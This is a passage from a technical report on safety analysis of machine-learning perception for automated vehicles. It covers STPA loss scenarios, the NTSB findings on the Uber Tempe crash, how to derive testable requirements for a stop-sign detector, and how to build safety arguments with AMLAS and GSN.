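The fourth step has long been less orderly than the third, and practitioners have complained that it feels ad hoc. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a stricter procedure. John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, divides scenarios into four classes according to where in the control loop things go wrong. Each class has a template for each type of UCA, making 16 in all. For UCA-1 the templates give:

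| Class | Template for a command not provided | Stop-sign vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | The inputs correctly show the context, but the controller does not give the command | The database shows a stop sign for this lane, but the decision component does not brake |
| 2. Unsafe feedback | The context is true, but the inputs do not adequately show it | The vehicle is approaching a stop line, but the database shows no sign for its lane |
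| 3. Unsafe control path | The controller gives the command, but the process does not receive it | The decision component commands braking, but the command never reaches the brakes |
| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The process receives the command but does not respond properly | The brakes engage, but the vehicle slides over the line on ice |

The six UCAs in the brake table would produce 24 of these outline scenarios. The analysts look for solutions before adding detail, since one change may deal with a whole class of scenarios. For instance, a second source of information about signs would help with many Class 2 scenarios, whatever made the detector miss a sign. The analysts then refine the scenarios and look for more specific solutions.

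To refine a Class 1 scenario, analysts ask the system's experts why the controller would make this decision, first assuming that something is broken, then assuming that everything works as specified. On one project, this took less than 15 minutes. For more rigour, analysts can consider each part of the controller in turn: its responsibilities, decision rule, process model, interpretation of inputs, operating mode and other inputs.

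In a companion tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), Thomas also applies the four UCA types to the process model. The controller may fail to update it, update it wrongly, update it too early or too late, or stop updating it too soon. The first type includes default values, which matter a lot for a detector because if the process model starts at "no stop sign", the decision component can't distinguish a crashed detector from a road with no stop sign.

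Thomas's example is the Mars Polar Lander, which shut off its engines above the surface. In the scenario from the Class 1 template, the touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air, and the controller disables the thrusters anyway. The scenario leads directly to a requirement, even though it sounds absurd: the software must not cut the thrusters without an active landing signal. The real software lacked this requirement, and the safety assessment, which relied on failure-based methods, missed it.

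Thomas lists 14 applications of the procedure, in fields from nuclear power to software at Google, and reports that every one revealed critical scenarios that people had missed. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because he gives no counts and a second look by any method is likely to find something new. He also acknowledges that the procedure takes longer to teach and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

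The better argument for the templates is that a reviewer can see when a cell is empty. Jatho and colleagues worried that STPA depends heavily on who takes part, and the templates should reduce that problem for the outline scenarios. People who know the system still have to supply the detailed causes.

### Changing labels in the Tempe accident

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed what the software did.

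The system reported no sensor failures. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 107 metres, and tracked her until the collision, but it did not predict her path correctly until it was too late. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why. The software gave each object a goal that depended on its label. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, while it gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions), but did not use that history when the label changed.

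| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's path |
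| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, fully in its path |

At 2.5 seconds the label was "bicycle", which is nearly right for a woman pushing one. The software still got her path wrong, because it predicted that a bicycle would follow the lane and had just discarded most of the positions that showed her crossing it.

The Volvo was then about 46 metres away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits the vehicle needed about 42 metres to stop, so it would have had just enough room if the software had made a correct prediction and acted on it immediately.

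The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the system could check the hazard or the human operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator. By the end of the pause, braking within Uber's limits could not prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make the impact less severe. The system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

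The unstable labels are a Class 2 cause because they gave the rest of the software incorrect information. If path prediction counts as part of the controller, the discarded history is a Class 1 cause, because the software had the correct positions and did not use them. The pause is also a Class 1 cause. A more accurate classifier would have helped, but an analyst could have found the other two problems by assuming that labels would sometimes change and working out what the software would do next.

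Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and to brake immediately in an emergency. It ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version and reported that the vehicle would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Because Uber had changed several things, this simulation doesn't show how much keeping the tracking history contributed.

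The crash had other causes. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the brake module had no way to choose between commands from the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB also found that the operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been attentive.

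The NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* notes that the woman was crossing outside a crosswalk, but this was foreseeable. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block. Uber's training prepared the operators for this, but the software's designers had not planned for it. To find that kind of cause, analysts have to examine the people who build the system as well as the vehicle.

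### Tracing a missed sign into development

The detector missed the half-covered stop sign because it scored the sign at 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. Both the low score and the threshold trace back to decisions by the development team, which are commands in the control structure. Analysts can therefore write unsafe control actions (UCAs) for these decisions in the usual form.

| Stage | Possible UCA by the development team, all linked to H1 |
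|---|---|
| Data collection | Collects images only in winter when the fleet will drive all year |
| Labelling | Tells annotators to skip signs that are more than half covered when the operating domain includes tree-lined streets |
| Training | Trains the model to treat all errors as equally bad when half-covered signs are rare in the data |
| Threshold choice | Raises the threshold to reduce false alarms when half-covered signs score below the new value |

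The labelling instruction is the most damaging of these. If annotators skip a half-covered sign, the training process treats it as background, so the model learns to give such signs low scores. Collecting more summer images under the same instruction could make this worse.

Leaving half-covered signs unlabeled can also hide the problem from testers. Suppose a test set has 10,000 stop signs, 100 of them half covered, and the detector finds 97% of the clear signs and 20% of the covered ones. Its overall sensitivity is 96.2%, which looks fine even though it missed 80 of the covered signs. If the annotators skipped the covered signs in the test set as well, the measured sensitivity is 97% and those 80 misses are not recorded.

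Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch this sign, but it could also bring back H2 by restoring the false alarms that led the team to raise the threshold. A better solution is to correct the labelling instruction and retrain the model. The team would not have found this solution if the analysis had stopped at "detector misses sign".

### DeepSTPA and the value of a bigger diagram

Only two of the 31 published analyses in the survey by Qi and colleagues modelled development. The survey started with 144 search results and excluded duplicates, papers that mentioned STPA only in passing, and papers that did not really combine it with machine learning. Seventeen of the 31 modified STPA or combined it with another method, but all treated the model as a single component.

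Qi and colleagues therefore proposed DeepSTPA, which adds control loops to the control structure for each stage of the model's life (data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment). It also divides the model into its layers, the successive steps of calculation between input and output, and shows what each layer passes to the next.

They demonstrated it on an automatic emergency braking system that uses reinforcement learning. In the development loops, they found unsafe control actions such as a developer writing an incomplete reward function, the formula that scores the program's behaviour during training. If the formula leaves out a secondary goal, the program may learn to brake badly. Inside the model, the unsafe control actions they listed included a layer scanning its input through too large a window, or in steps that are too big, which loses detail.

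The first of these fits the UCA format well because a person makes a decision that can lead to a hazard. The second does not, because a window size is a design setting rather than a command. It would make more sense as part of a loss scenario for "the braking component does not provide the correct signal". The resulting safety requirements, such as data augmentation (making varied copies of the training examples), are mostly standard training techniques. They could be useful, but a team could adopt all of them and still have a dangerous system.

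Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with an earlier published analysis of emergency braking that used ordinary STPA. They rated ordinary STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively", but did not report how many each method found. They also rated DeepSTPA high on time, cost and complexity, and ordinary STPA low. The earlier analysis came from a different team and covered a simpler system without the reinforcement-learning model, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to the method.

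The argument for DeepSTPA is that modelling more control actions may lead to more UCAs, scenarios and requirements. The list almost certainly gets longer, but the analysts don't necessarily find more hazards, because they define those in the first step, before they draw any control structure. A larger diagram mostly adds causes, and it takes hours that the team could have spent analysing the brake command. A fair test, which Qi and colleagues did not run, would give two equally skilled teams the same system and the same amount of time, then count the scenarios that led to a design change or that later testing confirmed.

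Development loops are worth including for any classifier, because a diagram of the vehicle alone would leave out causes such as the labelling instruction and Uber's failure to plan for mid-block crossings. They don't require a new method, since PHASE and two of the papers in the survey cover development with ordinary control structures. *RL-STPA* also keeps the familiar steps and reinterprets them for trained control policies. Layer-level detail is harder to justify as a routine step. It makes sense when a scenario already suggests a cause inside the model, for example if the detector keeps missing small, distant signs in clear images that resemble its training data.

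## Turning causes into requirements the classifier can be tested against

For the loss scenario in which a branch hides half the sign, a testable requirement must specify how many signs the detector may miss and how close the vehicle may get before a detection comes too late. The requirement "the detector shall detect half-covered stop signs" can't be tested because it specifies neither.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, recommend writing such requirements twice. Safety engineers first state what the component must do for the vehicle, without mentioning any machine-learning measure. Developers then translate this into terms they can measure on a model. For example, a requirement to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away becomes, in part, a limit on the boxes the detector draws around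 them. A box may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that holds the whole pedestrian. The translated requirements have to cover performance (how often the model is right) and robustness (the conditions in which it has to stay right).

### The BSI stop-sign requirements

In Hawkins's example for BSI, safety analysts first set the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs the vehicle is likely to meet over that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign.

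Each sign appears in many camera frames, so the designers have to decide how many of those frames must contain a detection before the decision component acts. They also have to decide how far from the sign the detection must happen. That distance depends on the vehicle's top speed and its braking on the worst roads, and it should let the vehicle stop without braking hard.

Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements (SR) for the detector:

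- **SR1:** It detects stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **SR3:** It places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Hawkins gives no figures for speed, braking or frame rate, so developers who borrow these requirements have to check them against their own vehicles. At 50 km/h with hard braking, the vehicle in the earlier calculation had about 43 frames to find the sign. With comfortable braking of 2 m/s², it needs 55 metres to stop, which leaves about 18 frames. Above about 61 km/h, even a detection at 80 metres is too late for a comfortable stop.

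SR2 has at least three readings. It most likely means that the detector must report no sign in more than 99% of sign-free frames. Taken literally, it could permit false detections in up to 99% of sign-free frames, which is absurd. It could also forbid only false detections that the model reports with more than 99% confidence.

Even under that reading, a detector running at ten frames a second could make a false detection every ten seconds on average. Whether this matters depends on the decision rule. If the vehicle brakes only after three detections in a row, and the errors are independent, it will brake needlessly about once in 28 hours of driving. But the errors may not be independent, since an advertisement with a picture of a stop sign could cause a false detection in every frame. A better SR2 would limit how often the detector reports a false sign for long enough to cause braking.

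SR3 gives a distance but no rate, so a strict tester would fail the detector for placing a single sign 1.3 metres off. SR3 also needs a percentage of signs or frames that must be within that distance, and a larger error that the detector must practically never exceed.

Hawkins then combines the three into one requirement for the model, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. This score summarises precision over the whole range of sensitivity, averaged over the classes. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, usually measured by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The model must reach 0.90 across ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obscuration, including signs 50% covered.

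The list of conditions is useful because it brings the half-covered sign into the requirements. The single score is harder to defend. Hawkins acknowledges that developers must show that 0.90 is enough to satisfy SR1, SR2 and SR3, but a model can reach 0.90 with different mixtures of missed signs, false alarms and misplaced boxes. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) shows that overlap can be a poor guide to safety. It proposes treating a pedestrian detection as safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. A predicted box that covers only 70% of the labelled box, and nothing outside it, fails despite an overlap score of 0.7. One that contains the whole labelled box but has two and a half times its area passes with a score of 0.4. Developers can use mAP to compare candidate models, but they should test each of the three safety requirements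 separately.

### Missed frames come in runs

Some made-up figures illustrate a more serious weakness in SR1. Suppose the vehicle is allowed to miss 0.01 stop signs per 1,000 miles and meets 50 signs over that distance. Its allowed miss rate is then 0.01 ÷ 50 = 0.0002, or 2 signs in 10,000.

Now suppose that the detector misses one sign in 1,000 in every single frame, perhaps because of leaves or an unusual design, and detects each of the others in 96% of frames. If every sign appears in the same number of frames:

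- Frames with a correct detection: 0.999 × 96% = 95.9%, which meets the 95% rule
- Signs missed per 1,000 miles: 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, which is five times the budget

The 95% rule looks safe only if errors on successive frames are independent. If they were, a detector that misses 5% of frames would miss all 18 frames of a sign less than once in 10²³ signs. But successive frames show the same sign behind the same branch, so a detector that misses the sign in one frame is likely to miss it in the next.

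At the other extreme, all the missed frames could come from signs the detector never finds. The proportion of missed signs would then equal the proportion of missed frames, and the detector would have to be right in 99.98% of frames to stay within the budget. A real detector falls between the two extremes, and its per-frame score can't show where. The main requirement should therefore be set per sign: for at least 99.98% of stop signs, the detector must find the sign in enough frames before the last point from which the vehicle can stop. Showing that a model meets a requirement this strict takes a very large number of test signs.

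Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a similar problem for aircraft. A camera-based system warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign, and its budget also happens to be 2 missed signs in 10,000. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. If errors are independent, the chance of seven or more misses is:

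P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

Here *p* is the chance of a miss on one image, and C(12, k) is the number of ways the detector can miss exactly *k* of the 12 images. A *p* of 12.4% just meets the budget. Pai sets the limit at 10%, at which the detector misses about 5 signs in 100,000.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that engineers may assume independence when they set the requirements, as long as they verify the system on realistic sequences of images. This works because Pai also keeps a requirement on whole signs. However, Pai goes too far in arguing that the per-image limit guarantees that the system meets the budget. A detector that misses one sign in 1,000 in every image of that sign can satisfy the 10% limit and still exceed the budget fivefold. The per-image limit is a useful target during training, but the aircraft's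 safety depends on the requirement on whole signs.

*The missing link* offers a more general way to connect frames to crashes. It divides an overall risk budget among hazardous misperception patterns, each of which pairs a driving scenario with a sequence of errors:

risk from a pattern = how often the scenario occurs × probability of the error sequence × probability that the sequence causes a crash

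Developers calculate the second factor from the per-frame error rate, using what the paper calls a linking expression. They can use a different expression for each condition. For example, they can treat errors as independent in rain but not when a car's surface reflects the sensor's signal badly.

In the worked case, a car with a laser-based detector approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Its software keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row. Five more missed frames interrupt braking for long enough to cause a crash, so a crash takes at least 14 misses. In testing, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for the sample sizes, the miss rate could be as high as 11% in crowded scenes and 6.7% elsewhere. Crowded scenes therefore contribute almost 90% of the calculated probability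 of a dangerous sequence, although they make up about 4% of the frames. The developers' best next step would be to collect more crowded scenes.

The calculation assumes independent errors and gives a probability of about 1 in 10,000 approaches for a dangerous sequence. *The missing link* notes that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If the detector missed one stopped car in 1,000 this way, the true probability would be at least ten times higher.

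Requirements can also limit how long a run of misses lasts. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and found that the longest gap between detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. The car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

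*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, requires that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, the system must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame. This is better than a per-frame rate, but a system that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in every frame could still pass, because those failures would use only about a tenth of the 1% allowance. The percentage therefore still has to come from the risk budget.

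Developers can find such loopholes before they train anything. Hawkins and colleagues suggest validating requirements by simulating a system that meets them. For SR1, the simulated detector should be as bad as the requirement allows, with all its misses on a few signs. The simulated vehicle would soon drive through a stop sign, showing that SR1 is too weak.

### Sharing the budget with other components

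The detector may not have to meet the whole budget alone. Hawkins and colleagues allow a looser requirement if the vehicle has another source of the same information or if a person can step in. Suppose the vehicle also has a map of stop signs and brakes if either source reports one. It then misses a sign only if both sources do:

P(vehicle misses sign) = P(detector misses it) × P(map lacks it, given that the detector misses it)

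If the map lacks 2% of signs, and the detector is no more likely to miss these than others, the detector can miss 1% of signs and the vehicle will still meet its budget of 2 in 10,000. This makes the detector's requirement 50 times looser. But the map and the detector may both do badly with temporary signs at roadworks. If the map lacks 20% of the signs that the detector misses, the vehicle misses 2 signs in 1,000, which is ten times the budget. This can happen even if the map still lacks only 2% of all signs.

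If the company maps signs by sending out cars with the same detector, the map will lack the signs that the detector misses. The vehicle brakes when either source reports a sign, so it also brakes for false alarms from either. The budget for H2 (braking hard with nothing to stop for) therefore has to cover outdated signs on the map.

The analysts can use their loss scenarios to test for shared causes. For each cause of a missed sign, they can ask whether the other component would still work.

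| Cause of the missed sign | Second camera with the same model | Map | Safe stop after image rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels in the first camera | Works | Works if the sign is on it | Works if the damage is detectable |
| Branch over half the sign | Probably fails | Works if the sign is on it | Fails, because the image is sharp |
| Unfamiliar temporary sign | Probably fails | Probably fails | Fails |
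| Object database assigns the sign to a side road | Fails, because it feeds the same database | Works if it bypasses the database | Fails |

An analyst can therefore claim credit for a second camera against camera damage, but very little against branches. The analyst can claim no credit for the safe stop when the detector misses a sign in a clear image, because nothing triggers the stop.

The case for sharing a requirement among different kinds of sensor is stronger. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that directly validating a very low rate of dangerous sensing mistakes would require recording a year of driving by 3.3 million cars. If the sensors' mistakes are approximately independent, developers can test each sensor against a much looser target. Radar works in bad weather but may make mistakes around irrelevant metal objects, which are unlikely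 to affect a camera. Fog and rain affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but cameras tend to miss objects while lidar may report ones that aren't there.

Later work gives reasons for caution about relying on redundancy. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and lidar may both fail to distinguish the same stationary object from its background. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that developers cannot assume neural networks fail independently, even when the networks use different data sources, although its experiments did not cover combinations such as camera and radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds faults that arise before the software combines the sensors' data, such as frozen or delayed frames and poor calibration.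 Poor calibration can make objects appear in the wrong place while every sensor seems healthy.

Developers should multiply the two components' failure rates only if they have shown that the failures have separate causes. Otherwise, they should use the measured rate at which both components fail together. Until they have that measurement, the safe assumption is that the second component fails whenever the first does, so the detector must meet the full failure-rate budget by itself.

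A human fallback needs the same scrutiny. In Pai's example, losing the alert counts as a minor failure, with a target of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, because the alert is a backup for pilots, who are supposed to look for the signs themselves. But pilots who come to rely on the alert may look less carefully, and fog can hide a sign from both the pilots and the camera.

### Perception contracts

Requirements on error rates accept that the vehicle will occasionally fail. A perception contract takes a different approach. It defines a set of perception errors and proves that the controller keeps the system safe as long as every error stays within that set. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a rule *M* that gives, for each true state *x* of the system, the set of values *M(x)* that perception may report. The contract has two conditions:

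- **Conformance:** In every state and environment that the contract covers, the value that perception reports lies in *M(x)*.
- **Correctness:** The system stays safe whichever values from *M(x)* the controller receives.

A simple contract for the stop-sign vehicle could require the sign to be reported in every frame from 40 metres onwards, within 1.2 metres of its true position. At 50 km/h, the vehicle needs 20.7 metres to stop when braking hard on a dry road, and it travels 1.4 metres between frames. Suppose the decision component commits to a full stop as soon as the reported distance is 23.5 metres or less.

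In the worst case, the sign is just over 22.3 metres away and the reported distance is 1.2 metres too long. The decision component receives a distance just over 23.5 metres and does not brake. By the next frame the true distance is 20.9 metres, so any report within the contract triggers braking, and the vehicle stops with about 20 centimetres to spare. If the contract also allowed the detector to miss frames, the vehicle would have to start braking 1.4 metres earlier for each consecutive miss.

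The method is attractive mainly because this proof does not involve the neural network. The proof covers braking distances, and testing has to establish whether the detector meets the contract. *M* is hard to choose because the controller may not be safe under a loose contract, and the detector may not meet a tight one.

Li and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for a workable contract and applied it to a simulated aircraft landing by camera. The algorithm samples images, fits a contract to the errors it finds, and calculates all the paths the aircraft could take under that contract. If some paths leave the safe corridor, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, drops the lighting conditions with the worst errors and tries again. After 12 rounds, it found a contract under which the aircraft was provably safe. The aircraft stayed in the corridor in all 30 simulations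 under the remaining lighting conditions, but left it in eight of ten simulations under the discarded conditions. Some of the discarded conditions were surprising, such as near-normal daylight in which sun glare made the runway too bright.

The proof requires perception to conform every time, but only 92.4% of the sampled outputs did. For a second system, a drone flying through gates, 72.4% did. Conformance was higher along the simulated flights, at 98.6% for the first system and 93.6% for the drone. Still, "provably safe" here means safe if the contract holds, and in the tests it sometimes did not. As with SR1, we cannot tell from an average whether the violations are scattered harmlessly or all occur in one landing. The measured rates also apply only if real conditions resemble the sampled ones, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

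A contract can also work in reverse while the system is running, by taking a perceived value and returning a set that contains the true value with high probability, as in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023). Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a similar set to make a car more cautious. The controller acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one. They tested this in 54 simulated cruise-control scenarios, 45 of which ended in a collision or lane departure with the original perception. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened those trips by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the set at times left out the true state, so the controller was guarding against the wrong states.

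This kind of correction suits quantities such as distance better than the presence of a stop sign. If the detector reports no sign, the riskiest explanation is always that it has missed one, and a vehicle that acted on this would stop at every junction. The developers need other information, such as a map, to rule out a hidden sign. They can use a contract to prove that the vehicle stops for a sign in the object database, but whether a sign enters the database still depends on the miss rate per sign.

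## Building the safety argument from the analysis

The developers now have a limit on how many stop signs the detector may miss. In the safety case, they have to argue that this limit is strict enough and that the detector stays within it. They can take most of the argument's structure from published patterns, which are safety arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system.

### From the top claim down to a requirement

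Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani published a pattern in 2019 that gives each step of STPA a place in a GSN diagram. Engineers begin by claiming that the system is free from unacceptable risk. They split this into claims about each hazard, then each unsafe control action (UCA), each cause and each requirement. At every level but the last, they attach the STPA results as context and record their assumptions.

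| Claim | Context from STPA | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The system is free from unacceptable risks leading to the identified losses | Lists of losses and hazards | Mitigating the hazards deals with the losses they cause |
| The design mitigates each hazard | Control structure and list of UCAs | The control structure shows enough to find the UCAs |
| The design mitigates each UCA | List of scenarios and causes | Identifying the scenarios and causes mitigates the UCA |
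| The design addresses each cause | List of requirements | Verifying the requirements addresses all the causes |
| The developers have correctly and completely implemented and verified each requirement | None | None |

The paper's example is a controller for train doors. One hazard is a door closing on a person in the doorway, and one unsafe control action is that the controller does not open the door when someone is standing there. This could happen because the controller's process model is wrong or because the sensor does not detect the person. To address a wrong process model, the controller must open a partly open door whenever someone is in the doorway. The sensor must have a failure probability below 0.01 per year and be monitored continuously.

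The sensor requirement would be a poor template for a classifier requirement, because a camera with a person detector could run for years without breaking down and still miss people in dark coats.

One of the assumptions also needs rewording, because identifying a cause does not mitigate it. It would be better to assume that the list of scenarios includes every significant cause, which a reviewer can challenge by naming one that is missing. The top claim covers only the identified losses, so it could be true even if the engineers overlooked another loss.

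The claim in the last row has no supporting evidence. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani leave it undeveloped because implementation and verification are not part of STPA. A team could finish the argument for the door controller by reviewing the code and testing it against the requirement. A stop-sign detector has no written rules to review, so its developers need a different kind of argument.

### The AMLAS argument for the model

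AMLAS, the method from the University of York, provides that argument. Its top claim is that the machine-learning component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in a defined environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the six stages of AMLAS to a stop-sign detector. Each stage has its own GSN pattern, and the completed patterns together form the component's safety case.

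| Stage | What the developers argue | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets its allocated requirements in the defined environment | The detector finds signs within 80 metres and places them correctly |
| 2. Requirements | The measurable requirements on the model are a valid translation of the allocated ones, and the model meets them | A minimum detection score that must hold in rain, fog and glare |
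| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Every labelled box contains the whole sign, even the hidden part |
| 4. Learning | The type of model, its parameters and the training process are suitable | A log gives the reasons for choosing a widely used detector called YOLO |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that its developers have not used | Extra images combine fog, low light and partly hidden signs |
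| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the real system | The team repeats the tests after compressing the model for the vehicle's computer |

Paterson and colleagues also clarify a requirement that Hawkins worded ambiguously for BSI. In their version of SR2, the probability of a false detection must be below 1% in each frame.

The data stage is especially useful because it deals with causes that cannot be seen in the finished model. The requirement that every box contain the whole sign, "irrespective of any obscuration", rules out the earlier instruction to skip signs that were more than half covered. Hawkins adds that the team should train annotators to label partly hidden signs and should check a random sample of their work.

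The requirement for complete data is much harder to meet. The dataset must include images of every viable combination of six conditions: rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, obscuration and damage. Each condition has three or four settings, which gives 1,728 combinations. Hawkins's dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of traffic sign, or about 1,200 stop signs if every class has an equal share. Even if a third of the combinations never occur on real roads, there is only about one stop sign image for each of the rest. Hawkins reports having too few images of heavy rain and fills the gap with synthetic ones, but this doesn't show how many combinations are still missing.

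Relevance can fail in less obvious ways. The images come from Germany and the vehicle is for British roads, so Hawkins removes signs that Britain does not use. This does not correct for the signs' positions. Germans drive on the right, so most stop signs in the images will be on the opposite side of the road from where the vehicle will encounter them.

AMLAS users seem to have most trouble with the early stages. Paterson and colleagues describe the AI Clinician, which recommends doses for patients with sepsis. Setting its scope and safety requirements was a significant challenge, and clinicians, model developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatment together. The SMIRK team also stressed context and requirements when they used AMLAS for their pedestrian-braking system.

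### Joining the two patterns

AMLAS users state the assumption that "the system safety process" has identified the right requirements for the component. Paterson and colleagues exclude hazard analysis from the method, so a team can complete all six stages for a requirement that doesn't address the hazard.

In one case, a hazard that nobody had identified during design appeared when hospitals began using a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue on its map. More accurate classification would not have addressed this hazard. The finding led the team to re-evaluate the hazard analysis.

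STPA and AMLAS therefore fit together well. For each requirement that STPA assigns to the classifier, AMLAS's top claim can replace the undeveloped claim at the bottom of Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's pattern. Ordinary software and hardware evidence still supports requirements on the object database or the brakes. The STPA branch above the AMLAS claim shows where the requirement came from.

The safety argument would be circular if the developers justified the requirement by claiming that the vehicle is safe, and then claimed that the vehicle is safe because it meets the requirement. They can avoid this by supporting the requirement with evidence about the analysis, such as who took part, which scenario templates they filled in and what the reviewers found.

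Even when joined, the two patterns include no argument that a particular requirement is strict enough. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani assume that verifying the requirements will address all the causes, and Paterson and colleagues assume that the allocated requirements are correct.

SR1, which requires a correct detection in 95% of frames, could satisfy both patterns because it traces back to H1 (entering a stop-controlled junction without first stopping) and a team can test whether the model meets it. But a detector can meet SR1 and still miss five times as many signs as the budget allows. The joined argument must therefore also claim that the scenario will be rare enough if the detector meets SR1. A calculation or a worst-case simulation can support this claim.

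### One branch for the stop-sign detector

The loss scenario with a half-covered sign can serve as a complete branch of the argument. In the earlier example, the vehicle was allowed to miss 2 signs in 10,000. Suppose that 1 sign in 100 is half covered and that the safety engineers allot half of the allowed misses to these signs. Out of 10,000 signs, 100 are then half covered, and the detector may miss one of them. Requirement R1 is therefore that the detector must find at least 99% of half-covered signs early enough for the vehicle to stop before the line.

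- Claim 1: On city streets at up to 50 km/h, the vehicle poses no more risk to any group of road users than a careful and competent driver would. (Context: the lists of losses and hazards. Assumption A: these lists are complete.)
  - Claim 2: The vehicle enters stop-controlled junctions without first stopping (H1) rarely enough to satisfy Claim 1. (Context: the control structure.)
    - Claim 3: The decision component rarely fails to brake for a stop line that applies to its lane (UCA-1). (Context: the loss scenarios for UCA-1. Assumption B: they include every significant cause.)
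      - Claim 4: The vehicle misses no more than 1 sign in 10,000 because something half covers it.
        - Claim 5: R1 is strict enough to ensure Claim 4. (Assumption C: no more than 1% of signs are half covered at any time of year.)
          - Evidence 1: a survey of signs on the fleet's routes
          - Evidence 2: simulations of the vehicle with a detector that only just meets R1
        - Claim 6: The detector meets R1 in the vehicle. (This is the top claim of AMLAS.)
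          - Claim 7: The training and test labels include half-covered signs.
            - Evidence 3: the corrected labelling instruction and an audit of randomly chosen labels
          - Claim 8: The model meets R1 on signs its developers have not used. (Assumption D: the test signs are typical of the fleet's routes.)
            - Evidence 4: recordings of 299 approaches, each to a different half-covered sign, with no sign missed
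          - Claim 9: The model performs as well on the vehicle's computer as it did in development.
            - Evidence 5: the same 299 recordings, run on that computer

The number 299 comes from a short calculation. A detector that missed 1% of half-covered signs would have a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance, or just under 5%, of finding 299 in a row. A higher miss rate would make such a run even less likely. The neighbouring branch, which covers all other signs, allows only one miss in 9,900, so the same calculation calls for almost 30,000 signs without a miss.

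This branch depends most on Assumption C. Suppose the team did its survey in winter, and in summer leaves half cover 3% of signs. A detector that only just meets R1 would then miss 3 signs in 10,000 because of leaves alone, which is more than the budget for all signs. More testing against R1 would not reveal the problem, because the detector would still meet R1. The team can check the assumption by repeating the survey in summer, so the assumption should become a claim with its own evidence.

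Assumption D also matters a great deal, because if all 299 signs were in one neighbourhood, they might be half covered by the same kind of tree. The test would then provide little evidence of how the classifier performs on signs behind parked lorries or covered in stickers.

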